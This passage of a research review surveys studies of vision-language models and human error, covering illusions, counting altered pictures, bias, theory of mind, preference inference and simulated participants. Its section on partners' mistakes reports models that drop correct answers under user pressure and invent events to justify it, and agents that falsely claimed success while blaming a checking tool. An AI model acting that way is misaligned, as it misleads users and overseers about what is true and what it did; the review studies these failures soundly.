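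The researchers started the model's answer with "The line would hit the" and recorded how likely each digit was to come next. Between about layers 35 and 45, the correct digit, 1, became the most likely, with a probability of 40% to 50%. In later layers other digits overtook it, and at the end 5 had a probability of 29%, while 1 had only 4%. When the answer started with "The topmost dot is the", 1 stayed ahead and finished at 94%.

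Watanabe and colleagues infer that the model finds the correct dot and then replaces it with the answer a person would give, a tendency it learned from human descriptions of pictures. But 1 is a common digit, and it also begins 10 and 11, so the middle layers might have produced it whatever the slope of the line. The researchers could check this with a line that points to the eighth dot. If the model works out the answer, its middle layers should favour 8.

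The researchers also tried to correct the error by changing the prompt. Without help, the model's average choice was dot 5.45, counting from the top. The average moved to 5.35 when the prompt called the figure a visual illusion, 5.20 when it told the model to ignore prior knowledge, and 5.10 when it made the model reason about the picture. The average came close to the correct dot, at 1.35, only when the prompt gave the answer.

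The researchers then put 390 different introductions before the question. Some gave the model an identity, such as a sniper, a poet or an octopus, and others placed it in dense fog or zero gravity. The average answer stayed between 5.5 and 6.4, compared with 5.5 without an introduction. Watanabe and colleagues compare this to the way people continue to see an illusion after they learn the truth. However, none of these introductions contains information about where the line points, so if the model falls back on a number near the middle, there is no reason to expect them to help.

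These results come from one figure at one angle, and the internal evidence comes from one model. The probes show convincingly that Qwen2.5-VL-32B has information it doesn't use. To show that it shares a human bias, researchers would have to change the slope of the line and see whether the model's errors change as people's do. They would also need figures whose correct dot is near the middle, as Watanabe and colleagues recommend.

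### Counting what is usually there

Some errors are clearly unlike people's. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, altered pictures of familiar things, for example by giving a puma a fifth leg, adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or removing a star from a flag. Five leading models of the time, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. They averaged 17% accuracy on the altered pictures, and 2% on those of animals with an extra leg. About three-quarters of their answers about the altered pictures would have been right for the familiar versions.

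The 17% average overstates the models' accuracy because it includes yes-or-no questions about illusions, where guessing would score 50%. Without those questions, the average is about 11%. GPT-5, which the researchers tested later, scored 31% overall, with 85% on altered chessboards but only 5% on the animals.

People can also miss such details at a glance. When Vo and colleagues limited how long people could look, people scored from about 45% to 96%, but after two seconds they counted the legs almost perfectly. The models gained much less from being asked to double-check, which raised their scores by less than 3 points.

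Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, tested newer models on 554 pairs of pictures, such as a normal rabbit and one with four ears. The 16 models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the normal pictures, at 96.9%, but only 47.5% on the altered ones. The majority answers of 25 people scored 98.9% on the normal pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones, though a single person might make a few more mistakes.

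Of the models' errors on the altered pictures, 77% gave the usual number of parts. The models made this mistake far more often when a part was missing than when there was an extra one. They had to answer without reasoning, but letting four of them reason raised their accuracy by only about 4 points on average. Warning the models that some pictures might be altered helped about as much.

How much a model relies on what is usual depends on the subject. According to *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5's accuracy in counting fell from 93% on the original pictures to 15% on the altered ones, but in industrial pictures it rose from 73% to 85%.

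The models seem to make this error because they recognise the subject. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, the models' accuracy rose from 17% to 38%. Alzahrani and colleagues got a smaller improvement by blurring everything except the parts to count. Replacing a word like "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the picture must have triggered the usual answer. In *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), making the task unfamiliar by flipping the pictures and calling the things to count "items" improved all 14 models tested, but their accuracy still averaged only 21%.

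As with the Watanabe illusion, the information is present inside the model. Vo and colleagues trained a classifier on the output of the vision encoder in a small LLaVA model, and it distinguished four-legged animals from five-legged ones 95% of the time. The full model was right 50% of the time, because it almost always answered "four". This is better evidence than the logit lens gave for Qwen, since the correct answer varied from picture to picture and the classifier couldn't succeed by favouring one number.

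These errors can come from patterns within a picture as well as from knowledge learned from the web. Vo and colleagues also drew grids in which the number of shapes followed a pattern in every cell but one. The models counted the shapes in that cell correctly 22% of the time, and more than half of their wrong answers were the number that would have fitted the pattern. The grids were new to the models, so the expected number must have come from the rest of the picture.

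Training can reduce these counting errors. Moondream-2B, a tiny model that counts objects by marking where each one is, scored 74% on the animals with extra legs, compared with 2% for the much larger models in the main test.

People also use expectations to interpret what they see, which may be why they miss a fifth leg at first. They notice it after another second or two. A model that keeps reporting four legs is making a systematic error, but it doesn't share a human bias.

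### Judgement and choice

Research on errors of judgement makes little use of pictures. An early exception, *Behavioral Bias of Vision-Language Models* (Xiao, Lin and Chiu, 2024), tested six models that are now old. Each model received a chart of a company's share price and a record of its earnings reports, and had to predict whether the price would rise or fall after the latest report.

The study tested for two biases known from human investors. Recency bias means giving too much weight to the latest events. The researchers tested for it using cases where the share price had moved one way after the last similar report but the opposite way after more than 80% of the similar reports in the period. Authority bias means trusting a prominent person too much. The researchers tested for it by adding an invented forecast to the prompt, attributed to someone like Warren Buffett, that contradicted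 the usual pattern.

Xiao and colleagues measured each bias as the share of a model's wrong predictions that matched the misleading cue, which was the latest price movement for recency bias and the famous investor's forecast for authority bias. For GPT-4o, this share was 1.9% for recency and 1.4% for authority. For the five open models, it ranged from 6% to 30% for recency and from 15% to 56% for authority. They conclude that the biases significantly affect the open models but barely affect GPT-4o.

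The conclusion about the open models doesn't follow from these figures. If prices move with the cue about as often as against it, a model that guessed at random would make about half of its errors in the direction of the cue. The highest figure, 56%, is close to that, and the others are lower. GPT-4o's figures show that it nearly always bet on the usual pattern, which the study defines as the unbiased choice, but its predictions were right only 58% of the time.

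Xiao and colleagues describe open models that reasoned correctly but then accepted a famous investor's forecast instead. A better measure, like the one in *CogBias*, would be how often a model changes its prediction when the forecast is added to the prompt. The finance study also had no human participants, so it can't show whether the models were as biased as investors are.

More recent evidence about choice comes mainly from text-only experiments. Bini and colleagues found that advanced models often answer rationally when a question has a correct answer, as the hospital problem does. A choice between a certain £50 and an even chance of £110 has no correct answer, because the better option depends on how much someone dislikes risk. In tasks about preferences like this one, they found that larger and more advanced models answered more like people.

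In Liu and colleagues' text-only experiments with gambles, by contrast, GPT-4o followed expected value much more consistently than people do, even when it played a participant. GPT-4o is an older model, so this doesn't directly contradict what Bini and colleagues found for more advanced ones. The tasks also differed, and GPT-4o had to reason step by step, which may have made it more likely to calculate expected values.

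Neither set of results shows what a VLM does when the evidence is in a picture. A model that calculates expected values correctly from text might still misread a chart, or follow a familiar pattern in it, as the models did with the grids. To find out, researchers could give people and VLMs the same share-price charts, with and without Buffett's forecast, and compare how much the forecast changes their predictions.

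## Can the models foresee when a person will go wrong?

Few studies directly test whether VLMs can foresee human errors. Most studies of illusions record whether a model makes the same error as people, and most studies of predicting people's errors use only text. The closest test with pictures has a model report both what is true of a figure and how it looks.

### How a figure is and how it looks

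In *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features of Illusions?*, Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025) used 14 well-known illusions. For the Ebbinghaus circles, they asked "Which red circle is bigger?" and, separately, "Which red circle appears bigger?" The correct answers are that the red circles are the same size and that the one surrounded by small circles appears bigger.

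A model that falls for the illusion names the same circle both times, making the human error without showing any sign that it can recognize it as one. A model that gets both answers right distinguishes the error from the fact, like a child who knows the marble is in the box but says Sally will look in the basket. A model would need both pieces of information to warn someone about the mistake.

The researchers also made fake illusions, like Ullman's lookalikes, to catch textbook answers. In these, the circle that appears bigger really is bigger, so the correct answer about size changes while the one about appearance stays the same. Control pictures left out the surrounding circles. The table shows how often both answers were right. For people, it uses the most common answers from 52 participants, who saw a subset of the pictures.

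| | Genuine illusions | Fake illusions | Controls for genuine illusions | Controls for fake illusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 75.0% | 14.3% | 75.0% | 52.4% |
| Claude 3.5 | 60.7% | 0% | 75.0% | 11.8% |

GPT-4o did better than people on the genuine illusions, where people were often wrong about the facts, especially with colours. The results on the fake illusions show that this advantage means little. The researchers scored each model only on fake illusions whose genuine version it had got right, which left 21 for GPT-4o and 17 for Claude. GPT-4o usually described the appearance correctly and then wrongly said that the circles were really the same size. Claude did this for 16 of its 17. Two LLaVA models got almost none of the genuine illusions right and weren't tested on the fake ones.

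Shinozaki and colleagues think that the models, or at least GPT-4o, were repeating what they had learned about each illusion. Claude's results on the controls suggest another cause. For most of the plain figures with a real difference, it answered that there appeared to be a difference but wasn't. Nothing in those pictures resembles an illusion, so the question may have suggested one by distinguishing appearance from fact.

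The prompt also asked how the figure appears "subjectively to you", which isn't quite a question about people. A model that reports two equal circles is marked wrong, even if it could have predicted what a person would say. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was much better at distinguishing how a figure looks from how it is in Watanabe's tests, but those also asked only how the figures looked. A direct test would ask the model which circle most people will pick.

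### Predicting a wrong prediction

Nutchanon Yongsatianchot's *The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models* directly examines what people will get wrong, although its predictions come from text. The curse of knowledge is the tendency for what we know to distort our judgement of what someone else believes. The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026).

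The task is a harder version of the Sally–Anne test, which the psychologists Susan Birch and Paul Bloom published in 2007. Alice puts her violin in a blue container and leaves. Her sister moves it to a red one and rearranges all four containers, so the red one now stands where the blue one was. Participants give the probability that Alice will look first in each container. Some know that the violin is in the red container, and others know only that it has moved. Alice's belief is the same either way, but people who know where the violin is give the red container a higher probability than those who don't.

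GPT-5 gave the blue container about 100% regardless of what it knew, so it didn't share the bias. When asked what the average participant would answer, it predicted 80–85%, but people actually averaged 59–71%. GPT-5 therefore predicted the error but underestimated its size, capturing only about half of the gap between people's answers and 100%.

GPT-5 was worse at predicting the bias itself, which is how people's answers change when they know where the violin is. People's averages varied by 12 percentage points between conditions, while GPT-5's predictions varied by no more than 5. GPT-5 also identified the right cause in its written reasoning only 15–21% of the time. It more often attributed the error to Alice, suggesting that she might confuse the containers' positions, although the participants are the ones making the error. Yongsatianchot found that about half of GPT-5's reasoning referred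 to studies in which 80–90% of people choose the original container. Those studies usually have only two containers, so GPT-5 may have applied a familiar figure to a different task.

The older models predicted people's answers less accurately. GPT-4o-mini predicted that people would name the places where the violin might actually be, and GPT-4o predicted that people would do worse than they did. When the task used pictures instead of text, GPT-5's own answers followed the same pattern, but Yongsatianchot reports no separate predictions of people's answers to the pictures.

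### When a partner is already wrong

Noticing a mistake someone has already made should be easier than foreseeing it, but it still requires a model to recognise that the other person has different information. Suppose two people plan a route by phone, each with a map the other can't see, and one says "turn left at the church". If their maps show different churches, the instruction will seem clear to both but send one of them the wrong way.

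*Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) tests whether VLMs recognise such misunderstandings in conversations between people with different private information. Some models, most clearly Qwen3-VL-8B, judged that two people understood each other when it was only possible that their words referred to the same thing. The study covers only open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, and the error varied across models.

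*PARLEY* (November 2026) pairs two models, gives them different information about a puzzle, and has them solve it by talking. In one game, they had to make two grids match. A checking tool reported one remaining difference, but both models declared that the grids matched perfectly and blamed the tool. In another game, one model submitted "pink flip-flop" as a missing item, learned that this was wrong, and submitted it again, while its partner kept giving vague descriptions of the remaining items.

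Neither agent in these examples challenged the other, but the transcripts don't show why. An agent may miss its partner's error, or notice it and go along with it. Asking a model about a picture before anyone disagrees with it could help tell these apart. A model that answers correctly and then changes its answer under pressure is deferring, while one that answers wrongly at first had no correct answer to defend.

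*Spatiotemporal Sycophancy*, by Tang, Jiao and colleagues, found that video models withdrew correct judgements after misleading feedback and often invented events or positions to justify the change. *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel*, by Pi, Miao and colleagues, reports that the tendency to agree with a user's mistakes is much stronger with images than with text. This might be because models have less confidence in their interpretation of images.

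*Uncertainty, Not Concealment* (November 2026) bears on that possibility. In its main example, a VLM receives an X-ray and a written report that doesn't match it. Earlier work had suggested that models detect such conflicts and hide them, because their internal activity carried a signal of the mismatch but their answers never mentioned it. *Uncertainty, Not Concealment* points out that the same evidence fits a model that never settles which source is right, and concludes that the model is uncertain rather than hiding a judgement. The remedy depends on the cause, because encouraging a model to speak up helps only if it has reached a judgement.

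Deferring to a user can also change what a model reports seeing. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) therefore measures whether a model's written reasoning adopts the user's suggested answer and whether it describes the image differently than it does without pressure. A model that still describes a blue umbrella but agrees that it is red has given in to the user, while one that now describes a red umbrella may no longer be using the image properly.

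Leaving an error uncorrected isn't always a failure. If someone asks who is holding "the red umbrella" and the only umbrella in the picture is blue, a helpful person may just answer. *FPCO-Dialog* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines both correction and cooperation in ten-turn conversations with 20 VLMs, in which the user starts with accurate descriptions and then keeps repeating a false one. A count of corrections alone can't show whether a model that didn't correct the user missed the error or understood what the user meant.

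### The assumption that people are rational

To foresee a bad choice, a model has to expect people to choose badly. The text-only study by Liu and colleagues, which found GPT-4o too rational to match people's choices between gambles, tested whether models expect this. It dates from 2024, and its models are now old. The study used 9,831 problems, each answered by at least 15 people. A problem might offer a choice between a certain $5 and a 50% chance of $10. The researchers asked each model which gamble a participant would choose, then compared its predictions with people's choices and with the choices that had the higher expected value (the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability).

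These are the correlations when the models reasoned step by step:

| | With people's choices | With the higher expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| People | | 0.48 |

GPT-4o's predictions were much closer to the rational rule than Llama-3-70B's, but no closer to people's actual choices. Having the models answer without reasoning first didn't help, and GPT-4-Turbo then sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers became less rational and matched people's choices better. GPT-4o could evidently model imperfect choices, but it didn't do so when asked to predict people.

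The second half of the study reversed the task by having the models infer someone's preferences from a choice. Someone who takes a red sweet instead of a blue one and a green one together must like red a lot, but taking one electric shock instead of two reveals much less. Participants in an earlier experiment had ranked 47 such choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for one item. The models compared the choices two at a time, and the researchers turned the results into a ranking. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's at 0.97 for sweets and 0.87 for shocks.

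People's own ranking for sweets correlated at 0.98 with a model of rational choice, so GPT-4o's apparent success was in matching people's tendency to overestimate each other's rationality.

Some later models have the same problem in a guessing game. Players choose a number from 0 to 100, and usually whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, the average will be about 50, so the best choice is about 33. If they all reason that far and choose 33, the best choice is 22, and with unlimited reasoning it is 0. A player who credits the others with too much reasoning picks too low a number and loses.

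*Strategizing with AI* (2025) tested language models on this game. The models overestimated opponents ranging from first-year students to experienced scientists, and often lost by playing "too smart", according to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* reports that the models included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, neither of which is from 2026.

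Newer results are mostly about what models choose for themselves. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that reasoning models still maximise expected gains unless told otherwise. But a model can choose rationally and still expect people not to, as GPT-5 did with the violin. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (September 2026) found that models and people reach their choices by different mechanisms, but noted that models have become better at predicting human behaviour, sometimes with deliberate help. The best models may therefore no longer make GPT-4o's assumption.

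### A shopper and two glasses

Expecting too much rationality also leads to wrong conclusions about what people want. Suppose a café sells juice in a tall, narrow glass and a short, wide one at the same price, and the short one holds more. An observer thinks there is a 90% chance that a shopper wants more juice and a 10% chance that she wants less. She takes the tall glass. (All the numbers are invented.)

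The first observer assumes that people choose what they want except for random slips 5% of the time. The second knows that 70% of people wrongly think the tall glass holds more. A shopper who wants more juice will then take the tall glass 70% of the time, and one who wants less will take it only 30% of the time, when she correctly judges that it holds less.

| | First observer | Second observer |
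|---|---|---|
| Wants more, takes the tall glass | 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 | 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.63 |
| Wants less, takes the tall glass | 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 | 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03 |
| Probability that she wants more | 0.045 ÷ 0.140 = 32% | 0.63 ÷ 0.66 = 95% |

The same choice made the first observer doubt what he had believed and the second observer more sure of it. If the first observer were an assistant that orders for her, it would now probably order less juice.

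More observations make this worse. If she takes the tall glass again the next day, the first observer treats it as a second independent slip, and his 32% falls to about 2%. The second observer knows that someone who misjudges the glasses once will probably do so again, so he learns little from the repetition and stays near 95%. In the inverse-planning calculation, β builds in the first observer's assumption that slips are independent.

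### Working out the preference and the error together

The second observer knew the 70% figure in advance. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that infers what someone wants and how she goes wrong at the same time. The sources of error it considers are false beliefs and temptation.

Their model of temptation is hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is how impatient the person is. If k is 1 and the delay is in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so she prefers $100 now. If the $100 is instead 30 days away and the $110 is 31 days away, they are worth $3.23 and $3.44 today, so she plans to wait for the $110, but when the thirtieth day comes she changes her mind and takes the $100.

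In the study's imaginary town, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. She didn't foresee that she would give in. Beth has similar tastes but knows her weakness, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. A program that allows only for random slips can explain each walk only as a mistake or an odd preference.

The program does the same kind of calculation as the observer in Nina's kitchen, but each hypothesis also includes how impatient the person is and whether she foresees her own temptation. In one test, someone chose doughnuts on two days and took the long route to the café on the third. Although she chose doughnuts more often, the program gave a 59% probability that she prefers the café, because the detour makes sense only if she was avoiding something. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% agreed, with a margin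 of error of 7 points, so people were about evenly divided.

In another experiment, people who had seen the walker choose the café before and knew that she was familiar with the town rated temptation as the best explanation. People without that information more often suggested that she preferred the second doughnut shop or hadn't known about a nearer one. People seemed to insist on treating each other as rational with the sweets, but they don't when a lapse has a familiar reason. They still need information about the person's past or knowledge to choose between the explanations.

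### Why watching isn't enough

The program could separate what a person wants from the errors they make because Evans and colleagues had specified which errors to consider. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that without some such assumption, no observer can separate the two, even one who knows what the person would do in every situation.

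Three terms describe a person. The reward function R is how much she values each action in each situation. The planner p is how she turns these values into action, including all her biases. The policy π is what she does, so p(R) = π. The observer sees only π and has to infer R and p.

For any R at all, there is a planner that produces π, namely one that ignores R and always does what she does. Her behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. Take a shopper who always chooses the taller glass:

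| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| More juice | Tries to get it, but misjudges tall glasses |
| The taller glass | Perfectly rationally |
| Less juice | Always goes for what she thinks is the worst option, and misjudges tall glasses |
| Nothing | Takes the taller glass regardless |

All the rows predict the same choice every time, so watching her for longer can't show which row is right. An assistant that has to act for her without knowing this has no safe option either. Whatever it does, some set of wants would make the result at least half as bad as the worst it could have achieved.

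Scientists often choose the simplest of several rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. On that measure, the second and fourth rows are about as simple as an explanation can be, since they need little more than a description of what she does. The third row reverses both the wants and the planner of the first, which adds almost nothing to the program's length. Choosing the simplest explanation therefore doesn't show whether someone wants more juice or less.

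The first row is the sensible explanation, but it is probably more complicated, because it has to include how strong the error is, which glasses cause it and which people make it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is more complicated but don't prove it. Their proof of the earlier steps also depends on a reasonable programming language, since an odd one could make any explanation short.

An observer can still predict which glass she will take, because all four rows agree on that. The result matters for judging whether she went wrong, which requires knowing what she wanted. Illusions avoid this problem because measuring the circles shows which is bigger, but there is no comparable way to check whether a choice was a mistake. Asking her what she wanted helps only if the observer assumes that she usually means what she says, because in the proof her answer counts as more behaviour.

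### What added assumptions can do

People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They hope that a few of these assumptions will be enough for a machine to learn the rest from data.

The 70% in the juice example could come from such an assumption. Researchers could pay people for each correct judgement of which glass holds more. If they assume that participants want the money, they can treat wrong answers as errors rather than preferences. If they also assume that shoppers misjudge glasses the same way participants do, they can apply the 70% to the café.

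*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tried this approach with simulated people who each had one of five biases. Programs that learned how a person makes choices were better overall at inferring what the person wanted than programs that assumed perfect choices or random mistakes. As Armstrong and Mindermann explain, the programs that learned still needed a starting assumption, either that people are close to rational with some noise or that their goals are known in some of the tasks.

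*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) considers yes-or-no decisions in which a person's preference is how they trade off two kinds of mistake, such as treating a healthy patient and missing a sick one. It shows that, under certain assumptions, this trade-off can be identified exactly even from suboptimal decisions, and that identifying it is easier when the cases are uncertain. Cautious and relaxed doctors do the same thing when the evidence is overwhelming, so their decisions differ only in doubtful cases.

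Knowing a person's bias can help an observer infer preferences that rational behaviour would hide. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a hole. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her path doesn't show her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she prefers, so an observer who knows about her optimism can tell which one it is.

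The assumptions don't have to be exact. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) found that, under certain conditions, small errors in the description of a person cause only small errors in what an observer infers she wants. In the juice example, if the observer thinks that 60% of people misjudge tall glasses instead of 70%, the observer's confidence that the shopper wants more drops from 95% to 93%. Leaving the bias out would be a more serious mistake.

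*What Do You Think I Think?* (2026) built a learning agent on this principle and had people teach it. Teachers' biases can give them a wrong idea of what the learner believes, which leads them to give unhelpful lessons. The agent estimates when this is likely to happen and adjusts its feedback to prevent it. In an in-person study, people taught this agent more informatively than they taught versions without this ability, and they found its feedback more helpful. The agent is a purpose-built system, not a VLM, and it considers only the two biases its designers gave it. Its method also needs too much computation for more complicated tasks.

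## How far can their predictions of human behaviour be relied on?

Different uses of a model's predictions need different kinds of accuracy. Suppose a model predicts which glass people will choose in the café. An assistant could use the prediction to order for one customer, and the owner could use it to decide how many glasses of each kind to buy. A researcher could use the model in place of human participants to study whether printing the volume on the glasses changes people's choices.

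If 90% of shoppers want more juice and 70% of people misjudge the tall glass, 66% of shoppers will take it. Predicting "tall" for everyone is right 66% of the time, so predictions about individual shoppers are useful only if they are right more often than that. The owner needs only the overall figure, which a model can get right while being wrong about many individuals, as long as its errors in the two directions cancel out. The researcher also needs simulated shoppers to vary as much as real ones, groups such as children and adults to differ in the right way, and the predicted response to the new label to be right even though nobody has tried it yet.

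### Anticipating an accident

Predicting a collision often means anticipating what drivers and pedestrians are about to do. In *Mind the Gap*, Ryu and Wallraven (2026) compared 30 licensed drivers with five VLMs on 100 traffic videos, half of which ended in an accident. They cut five overlapping two-second clips from each video, the last ending half a second before the collision, or half a second before the end of the video if there was no accident. After each clip, the drivers and the models predicted whether an accident was about to happen.

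The table shows their F1 scores, averaged over the two possible answers. A perfect score is 1, random guessing gives about 0.5, and always choosing the same answer gives 0.33.

| Time from the end of the clip to the event | 4.5 s | 3.5 s | 2.5 s | 1.5 s | 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| o4-mini | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
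| InternVL3 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Gemini and o4-mini outscored the drivers on the earliest clips, which gave little information. The drivers improved greatly as the accident approached, while the models improved only slightly. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

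Agreement among the drivers also rose, from 0.13 on the earliest clips to 0.77 on the last, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. When the researchers asked each model the same question in six wordings, the agreement between its answers never reached 0.3. Just before an accident, a model's answers to two wordings of the question differed more often than two drivers' answers did.

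An eye tracker recorded where the drivers looked. For the open models, Ryu and Wallraven estimated which parts of the image most affected the answer. They then ranked seven categories, such as vehicles, people and road surface, by how much attention the drivers and the models gave each. The drivers' rankings were more similar to one another than to InternVL3's. In the example videos, InternVL3 matched the drivers well while they kept looking at the same things, but not when they turned to something new, such as an overpass or an overhead sign.

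Looking in the wrong place doesn't seem to be the main problem, though. Highlighting the areas where people had looked raised the commercial models' scores by less than 1% and the open models' by about 4%. Telling the models what to watch, such as the vehicles, helped a little more. In the accident videos, models whose attention more closely matched the drivers' were no more accurate.

### Predicting one viewer's reaction

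Unlike a prediction about a collision, a prediction about a person's opinion can be checked only against the answer that person gives. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (June 2026), Shrestha, Jiang and colleagues tested whether models can predict such opinions. They had 673 American adults each watch two short Instagram videos and rate how emotional, dramatic and novel the videos were, using 17 seven-point scales. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3 Omni received the same videos and a profile of each participant, including age, gender, income and appetite for new sensations, and predicted the ratings.

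Each model's agreement with the participants was 0.14, on a scale where 1 means identical ratings. Agreement between people was only 0.29, so even a very good model would often be wrong about an individual.

The two models had different weaknesses. Gemini's ratings were too low, averaging 2.66 compared with people's 3.51, but it better predicted which ratings would be relatively high (a correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.24 for Qwen). Qwen's average was closer, at about 3.9, but its ratings clustered near the middle of the scale, with a standard deviation of 0.82 compared with 1.43 for people. Qwen would therefore be better for estimating a rough average, although it barely distinguished one viewer from another.

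When the researchers shuffled the profiles among the participants, Gemini's agreement fell from 0.14 to 0.02, but Qwen's fell only to 0.12, so Qwen had made little use of the profiles. Adding the profiles to a statistical model that included only information about the videos increased the share of variation it explained by 2.6 percentage points, so they contained some useful information, but not much.

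Both models also mispredicted differences between groups. They predicted higher ratings from younger viewers, although age made no significant difference in the human data. Women gave higher ratings than men, but the models underestimated the gap. Gemini's agreement was 0.24 for people under 39 and 0.05 for older people, so a study that relied on it would represent older viewers especially badly.

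Showing the models three examples of real participants' ratings raised agreement to 0.23 for Gemini and 0.19 for Qwen. Step-by-step reasoning lowered Gemini's agreement to 0.07 and didn't change Qwen's. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that people form these impressions quickly, while reasoning makes a model respond like an analyst. They recommend using simulated viewers to improve a study's design, not to replace its participants.

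### Taking part in experiments

Most comparisons between models and human participants give the model a written description of an experiment. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) instead had models take part in ten experiments through a web browser, seeing the screen and pressing keys as online participants do. It tested four inexpensive multimodal models (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.4 nano and Qwen3-VL-235B), with ten sessions per model for each experiment. The models did the tasks themselves rather than predicting what people would do, so the results mainly concern whether models can replace human participants.

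Each session received up to three scores between 0 and 1:

- Completion is the share of five basic checks that the session passed, such as whether it reached the end of the experiment.
- Accuracy compares the model with participants in the original study. A model that matches the average participant scores 0.5, and one that does a standard deviation worse scores 0.16.
- The third score measures behavioural signatures, the patterns that human data reliably show in an experiment, beyond the share of correct answers. In a foraging game, for instance, people stay longer in one patch when travelling to the next costs more. The model gets 1 for a signature it shows clearly, 0.5 if it leans the same way but the difference could be due to chance, and 0 otherwise.

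The overall score combines them:

overall = 100 × (0.15 × completion + 0.35 × accuracy + 0.50 × signatures)

The moral dilemmas and the gambles have no accuracy score because they measure preferences. The table shows the four models' average scores in sessions with enough data to test the signatures, next to those of a program that pressed random keys.

| Experiment | Overall, models | Overall, random keys | Signatures, models | Signatures, random keys |
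|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 83 | 38 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Choosing between gambles | 71 | 38 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Combining elements to discover new ones | 67 | 25 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Spotting phishing emails | 67 | 25 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| Repeated games with a partner | 54 | 41 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Searching a grid for rewards | 53 | 26 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Recalling word pairs | 38 | 24 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
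| Recognising pictures seen earlier | 35 | 32 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Judging the direction of moving dots | 34 | 33 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Foraging | 27 | 33 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

Only 167 of the 400 sessions passed every completion check. Most of the others ended because the model incorrectly signalled that the experiment was finished. The random program always finished, so completing an experiment shows very little.

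In every session that could be tested, the models tended to save more people in the moral dilemmas. In every session, they failed to recognise earlier pictures reliably or to stay longer in a patch when the next one was harder to reach. They did worse at foraging than the random program because they hardly ever left a patch. The low score on the moving dots may not reflect the models' ability, because a single screenshot can't show motion.

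Fernandez and colleagues distinguish signatures of human behaviour that an ideal player would also show from those that reflect a preference or a departure from ideal play. The models reproduced 31% of the first kind and 66% of the second. Four of the six signatures of the second kind are moral preferences, such as saving people over pets, so the higher figure doesn't show that the models share human errors.

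GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, averaged 0.66 on signatures, compared with 0.49 for the four cheap models, and got a perfect score on recognising pictures. Some of the failures therefore reflect the choice of cheap models. But GPT-5.6 Sol had only one session per experiment, which can mislead because a model often showed a signature in one session and not in the next.

To check whether the models used the screenshots, the researchers repeated four experiments with only the page's text. Overall scores fell by 53% for the moving dots, 49% for phishing emails, 43% for recognising pictures and 31% for moral dilemmas, although the last fall could be due to chance. The text still included the full emails, so the models apparently needed the screenshots to operate the page as well as to see the experiment's content.

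### A model trained on human choices

If ordinary models are poor substitutes for participants, training one on participants' choices might help. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, did this with Centaur, a version of the text-only model Llama 3.1 70B. They trained it on written records of 160 psychological experiments, containing over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They kept back a tenth of the participants and measured how well Centaur predicted their choices:

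score = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Each p is the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made, so a lower score is better. Centaur scored 0.44 (a typical probability of 64%), the original Llama 0.58 (56%), and psychologists' specialised models 0.56 (57%). Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them, but many individual choices remained uncertain, even though it was given each person's earlier choices.

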